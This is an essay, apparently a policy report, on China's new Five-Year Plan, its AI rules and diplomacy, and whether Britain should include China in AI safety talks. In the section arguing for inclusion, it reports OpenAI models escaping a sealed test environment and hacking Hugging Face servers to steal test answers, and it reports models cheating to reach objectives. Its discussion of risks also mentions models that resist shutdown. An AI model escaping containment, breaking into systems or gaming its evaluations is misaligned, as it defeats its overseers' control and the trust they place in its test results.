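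The institute also claims that the campaign against involution is a response to domestic waste, not to foreign complaints about overcapacity. Beijing rejects those complaints. Zhang (2026), in *China releases document on 'excess capacity' issue*, reported that the commerce ministry had called for a "comprehensive, objective and fair view" of the subject and warned against protectionism. The institute adds that mergers could produce stronger Chinese exporters, which foreign critics do not want. But Davey argues that trading partners' concern gives Beijing a strong incentive to rely less on foreign demand. Exports supplied around 30 per cent of China's growth in 2025. New tariffs would leave more unsold goods at home and make the price wars worse, so the threat of them can strengthen Beijing's domestic motive for the campaign.

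### Too many factories or too few customers

Several economists think the institute's account leaves out the main cause. Sorensen, in *China Says It Has Too Much Competition* (2026), argues that Chinese households receive too little of the national income to buy what the factories make. Household consumption is 40 per cent of GDP in China, compared with 58 per cent in Thailand, which is slightly poorer. Li, in *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China’s Domestic Demand Problem*, also considers weak demand the deeper problem. A 2025 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, goes further and argues that as long as Beijing puts production first, fixing one sector will only move the excess capacity to another.

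On this view, closing three of the five imaginary chip plants would not help for long, because the money would go into batteries or robots and the new factories would face the same shortage of customers. The institute recognises that demand is weak, and forecast that tackling it would be the top priority for 2025. But its four remedies are mostly about which province builds what, and could make Chinese industry more efficient without making households richer.

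There is evidence for both explanations. *Growth without profits* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, found that listed Chinese firms have become more productive since 2020 while their markups over cost have fallen. Both efficient and inefficient firms are cutting their margins. Weak demand would produce that result, and so would local governments that keep failing competitors alive. MERICS reports that 23.8 per cent of industrial firms made a loss in 2025, almost double the share ten years earlier. Better coordination should reduce that figure, but it would do little to reduce the overall surplus unless household incomes also rose. In *China's new Five-Year Plan will embrace industry*, Brown doubts that they will, because the previous Plan also ranked the domestic market in its top three and households have gained little. His point also shows a limitation of the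 institute's method, since a high ranking in a Plan does not guarantee results.

### Scientists and "red and expert" officials

The 2025 Recommendations made scientific and technical talent a national strategic priority, in wording similar to the Party's phrase for strategic deterrence. The institute expects compulsory AI education from primary school, more university places in strategic subjects and large retraining programmes. In April 2025, Xi had already called for AI education at every stage of schooling, in remarks translated by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

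Keeping skilled people is harder than training them. The institute says an overwhelming majority of the top Chinese-born AI researchers educated in the United States still stay there after their degrees. The Plan promises an immigration system for people with high-technology skills, including foreigners. It also aims to make it easier for researchers to take leave to start a company, or to hold a second job at one. Ben Murphy, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says this matters because a much larger share of scientific breakthroughs comes from state universities and institutes in China than in America, and companies often fail to turn them into products. But he thinks the Plan sets out many aspirations with few specifics.

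The Party wants technical skill in its officials too. It used to worry about choosing between "red" (politically reliable) officials and "expert" ones. Now it increasingly demands both, and moves managers from industries such as aerospace into senior political posts. The institute looked at ten rising officials born after 1970 who were deputy party secretaries in September 2024. Nine had a background in science, engineering or finance, and eight had worked in state-owned companies. It also reports that more than a third of the 205 full members first appointed to the current Central Committee are technocrats with scientific or engineering backgrounds, up 35 per cent on the previous committee.

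The institute concludes that a scientific or technical background increasingly predicts promotion. The Central Committee figure is reasonable evidence of a trend. The nine-out-of-ten figure is weaker evidence, because ten people are too few to show much and including finance makes nine easier to reach. A proper test would compare these officials with others of their generation who were not promoted.

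The Party is also holding officials to higher political standards. Investigations under its rules against extravagant and bureaucratic conduct have risen by more than 65 per cent since 2023. The institute cites an estimate that a record 14 per cent of officials may have faced disciplinary action in 2025. It attributes this to stricter enforcement, not worse behaviour.

Stricter discipline could work against the campaign against involution. Officials who fear punishment have reason to choose AI or semiconductors, which Beijing won't see as disloyal, over a less fashionable industry that suits their province better. Engineers sent in from outside may find it easier to close a failing local factory because they have fewer friends there. But they depend on Beijing for their next job, so they too have a reason to copy its priorities.

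## AI rules, safety diplomacy and Britain's dealings with China

Osman does not appear to have commented publicly on China's regulation of generative AI, or on whether other countries should invite China to AI safety talks. The only account of her view on British policy is second-hand, from a critical article Domino Theory published in the summer of 2025. *Why is the U.K. going soft on China* reported that she regularly speaks in the news about the importance of high-level dialogue and wider engagement with China, including in universities and business, but it didn't quote her or give her reasons.

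In September 2022 the Tony Blair Institute held a discussion in Washington on Chinese technology regulation with the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank. The Tony Blair Institute argued afterwards that democracies should treat Beijing's approach as a spur to improve their own policies, and should avoid a false choice between "us" and "them". In its 2024 paper on British policy, it listed managing the risks of frontier AI among the interests Britain shares with China, but didn't specify which risks. Its 2026 paper on the Five-Year Plan doesn't discuss AI safety.

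### What China requires of AI companies

In July 2023 China issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, one of the first binding sets of rules on AI that produces text, images or other content. They cover services offered to the public in China, but not systems a company uses only internally. Providers must obtain training data lawfully, label AI-generated images and video, and keep out content that threatens the state or breaches "core socialist values". Developers also need government approval before they release a model to the public, according to TIME's *Zhuang Rongwen*, a profile of China's chief AI regulator, and more than 40 models had received it by 2024. According to a 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, control of information was a central goal of the draft Measures and of two earlier Chinese regulations on algorithms. Fortune (2023) reported that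 the final version also encourages companies to help write international rules on generative AI.

The Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan treat AI safety partly as a matter of national security. They are the first to name industrial domains critical to national security, including AI. They also call for better AI laws, policies, application standards and ethical guidelines. Xi gave almost the same list in a July 2026 speech quoted in Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race*, and said the aim was to keep AI "safe, secure and controllable". The passage in the Recommendations doesn't specify any test for dangerous capabilities.

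### From "actively participate" to "lead"

The Tony Blair Institute expects China to be much more confident abroad under the new Plan. In 2020, the drafters wanted China to "actively participate" in reforming global governance, but by 2025 they wanted it to "lead" the international order in a fairer direction. In the institute's view, Beijing sees growing foreign interest in its ideas and believes China deserves a role that matches its economic and military power.

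However, the ambition is older than the new wording. Xi called for China to lead the reform of global governance in a foreign policy speech in June 2018, two years before the drafters wrote "actively participate". The idea now has a place in the Party's main planning text, but this does not show that Beijing adopted it only recently.

The 2025 text also puts Chinese frameworks at the centre of the country's diplomacy. The main one is "a community with a shared future for humanity", Beijing's name for its preferred international order. It includes the three initiatives Osman wrote about in 2023, on development, security and civilisation, and a newer one on governance. The initiatives offer other countries vocational training, development projects, and military and police cooperation, and promote each state's right to choose its own path. Osman's prediction that the first three would be central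 to Chinese diplomacy has held up well so far.

The institute expects Beijing to put more trade and legal pressure on countries that oppose it. The 2020 Recommendations focused mostly on hostile forces inside China, but the 2025 version calls for a stronger fight against foreign sanctions, interference and "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of one country's laws to punish conduct elsewhere. Laws passed in 2020 and 2021 let China answer American and European trade controls with similar measures, and its rare-earth limits on Japan show that it will also use such tools in political disputes.

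The institute says Beijing uses both persuasion and pressure in self-defense, to get other countries to accept its right to act freely within what it considers its own borders. Beijing considers Taiwan to be within those borders, so Taiwan and Japan have good reason not to be reassured.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Xi launched in Shanghai in July 2026, is a chance to test the forecast. Kynge reported that all 29 founding members are from the Global South, a loose term for developing countries that he stretches to include Russia. Other members include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Pakistan. Xi promised to help developing countries build their own AI capacity, and China plans to provide about 5,000 training opportunities through bodies such as the African Union. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from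 Kimi K3* (2026), Xi also called AI "a symphony of international cooperation" and warned against defining national security too broadly, a clear criticism of the United States.

WAICO fits the institute's forecast closely, since China founded it, set out its principles and is recruiting members with offers of help. But Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, seven months before the institute published its paper, so the launch confirmed a direction China had already made public. The institute also forecast greater pressure on opponents, but WAICO provides no evidence for this, as Beijing has so far used it only to offer inducements.

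Founding an organisation is also much easier than getting others to follow its rules. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes WAICO's message as access to AI for all countries, development alongside safety, and coordination linked to the United Nations. A government could agree with all of that without changing any of its regulations.

WAICO's appeal also depends on what Chinese companies are allowed to export. CIGI notes that neither Xi's speech nor the founding announcement explicitly committed China to open models. Kynge cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be allowed to download the companies' model weights. If Beijing stopped the downloads, WAICO's members would lose much of the benefit they hope to get from Chinese AI.

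### The case for including China in safety talks

Before Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, its politicians argued about whether to invite China. At the institute's Future of Britain conference that July, Sir Patrick Vallance, until recently the government's chief scientific adviser, said China was doing very important work on AI and "it doesn't seem sensible to me to exclude them", as The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023) reported. Vallance was a guest, so his remarks aren't the institute's policy, but they fit its practice of talking to Beijing. Blair met China's senior diplomat Wang Yi in 2023 and a senior Party official, Liu Jianchao, in June 2025.

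The argument for including China begins with the fact that it builds advanced AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, defended inviting China in a speech reported in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, saying there could be no serious AI strategy without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Since Kimi K3, it has been hard to dispute that China is one of them.

It also assumes that some of the risks cross borders. In July 2026, according to Chatham House, OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to their test. Both companies were American, but the models could have attacked a server in any country, and a Chinese model might do the same. The same week, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that every model it had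 examined sometimes cheated to achieve an objective.

If these risks cross borders, rules that leave out China have a large gap. Suppose Western governments made companies remove a model's ability to help design biological weapons before release, and China didn't. Anyone in London could download a Chinese open-weight model that still had the ability. Western companies would also complain that they had to follow a rule their competitors could ignore. Kenddrick Chan and Chris Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that rival regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards and disrupt AI supply chains.

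An agreement with China would therefore be valuable, but the evidence on whether talks would produce one is mixed. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley declaration, but it was not binding. The Carnegie Endowment traces China's AI safety body, CnAISDA, to a small group of scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s, and includes Chinese participation at Bletchley in the body's history. A separate Carnegie commentary (2024) called the decision to invite China politically difficult but correct.

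Before the summit, Garfinkel and Heim warned in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that the chance to bring China into global AI governance might be fleeting. A March 2026 Chatham House report suggests they were right to worry. It says the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, which makes coordination nearly impossible for now, and advises governments to prepare for an AI crisis that might make the two countries more willing to cooperate. Regular talks would be useful preparation, because officials who already know each other can share information much faster in an emergency.

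### Objections to inclusion

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, urged him to reconsider the invitation. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) reported that she stressed the need to work with allies. One obvious worry was that China would learn something useful. The AI minister, Jonathan Berry, answered in City AM's *UK minister* that the summit would deal only with safety, and that Britain would share technological advances only with its allies. That is a good answer for a summit, where people mostly exchange views, but it works less well for joint testing, because a method that reveals whether a model can attack a power grid may also show how to make it do so.

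Another objection is that Beijing's idea of safety includes censorship. Kynge writes that when Xi says AI should stay under human control, he effectively means control by Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China. A joint statement in favour of "safe AI" could therefore make political censorship look respectable. Negotiators can limit this danger by naming particular risks, such as cyberattacks or models that resist shutdown, and rejecting any general wording about harmful content.

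Verification is harder. Outsiders can test a Chinese model once it is publicly available, as British and American officials did with K3. But the OpenAI models escaped during an internal evaluation, and China's 2023 Measures wouldn't cover a similar accident in a Chinese laboratory because they apply only to public services. American laboratories raise the same problem, since the new US approval windows for models are voluntary. A first agreement could cover the reporting of serious incidents. Compliance would be partly checkable because victims outside the laboratory often notice an attack, but the agreement would not reveal accidents that stayed inside.

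Critics also argue that talks give Beijing prestige and influence for very little in return. *China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit*, published by an investment firm's Air Street Press, said democracies had little to gain from involving a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions. Excluding China would achieve less now that it has its own platform, WAICO. But Beijing built WAICO after Britain had invited it to Bletchley, so inclusion didn't persuade it to work only through shared institutions. Despite these objections, there is a good case for narrow technical talks with China, but a much weaker one for relying on its promises.

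### Britain's options in late 2026

The institute's 2024 paper argued that Britain had talked to China too little. British ministers had made only three trips there in the six years before David Lammy, then foreign secretary, visited in October 2024. The paper said that attacking the very idea of talking to China made it harder to press Beijing on matters such as the detention of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai.

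British ministers have since visited China much more often. Keir Starmer's trip in January 2026 was the first by a British prime minister in eight years, Kerry Brown (2026) noted in *Critics of Keir Starmer's trip to China*. Yvette Cooper went as foreign secretary in June and said she had raised Lai's case, but she gave no details when reporters asked about progress towards his release (Alliance News, 2026). The extra visits had not yet produced a visible result in that case, which the paper used as its example.

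The paper also argued that more people in government should understand China. It recommended courses in English on how the Chinese system works, because professional fluency in Mandarin takes about 2,200 hours of study and part-time courses rarely get civil servants near it. It proposed a central body to coordinate China policy and more public money for think tanks, some of which could go to the institute. The shortage of expertise evidently persists, since Hogg (2026), in *Britain can't do China policy without China experts*, was still calling for more in November. Hogg isn't an entirely independent source, as the institute had cited him in 2024.

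Andy Burnham, now prime minister, wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported that he wanted governments, not technology companies, to take the biggest decisions. On 30 November he warned that AI could become harder to control and that self-improving AI had come much closer in recent months, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (CNA, 2026).

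Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Beijing could probably accept much of this, since Xi called for human control, technological monitoring and emergency response systems in his WAICO speech. Independent checks would be the hardest part to negotiate, because they could mean letting outsiders examine Chinese companies' work.

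Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. But Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Britain could drop the independent checks to win both signatures, which would produce something close to another Bletchley declaration. It could also keep the checks and go ahead with a smaller group of willing countries, but the most important laboratories might then be outside the agreement.

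The government has decided to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks stall, Britain could end up with neither an agreement nor a law. A domestic law would at least give its negotiators a working example of independent checks to show other governments.

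Britain can also act without the G20. In July, Chatham House advised Britain not to follow if Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese AI, because a ban on open-weight models would do the most harm to firms that can't afford American prices. It cited an estimate from the American investment firm A16Z that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Those firms need to know which models are safe to use, and the AI Security Institute doesn't need Beijing's permission to test the ones Chinese companies publish.
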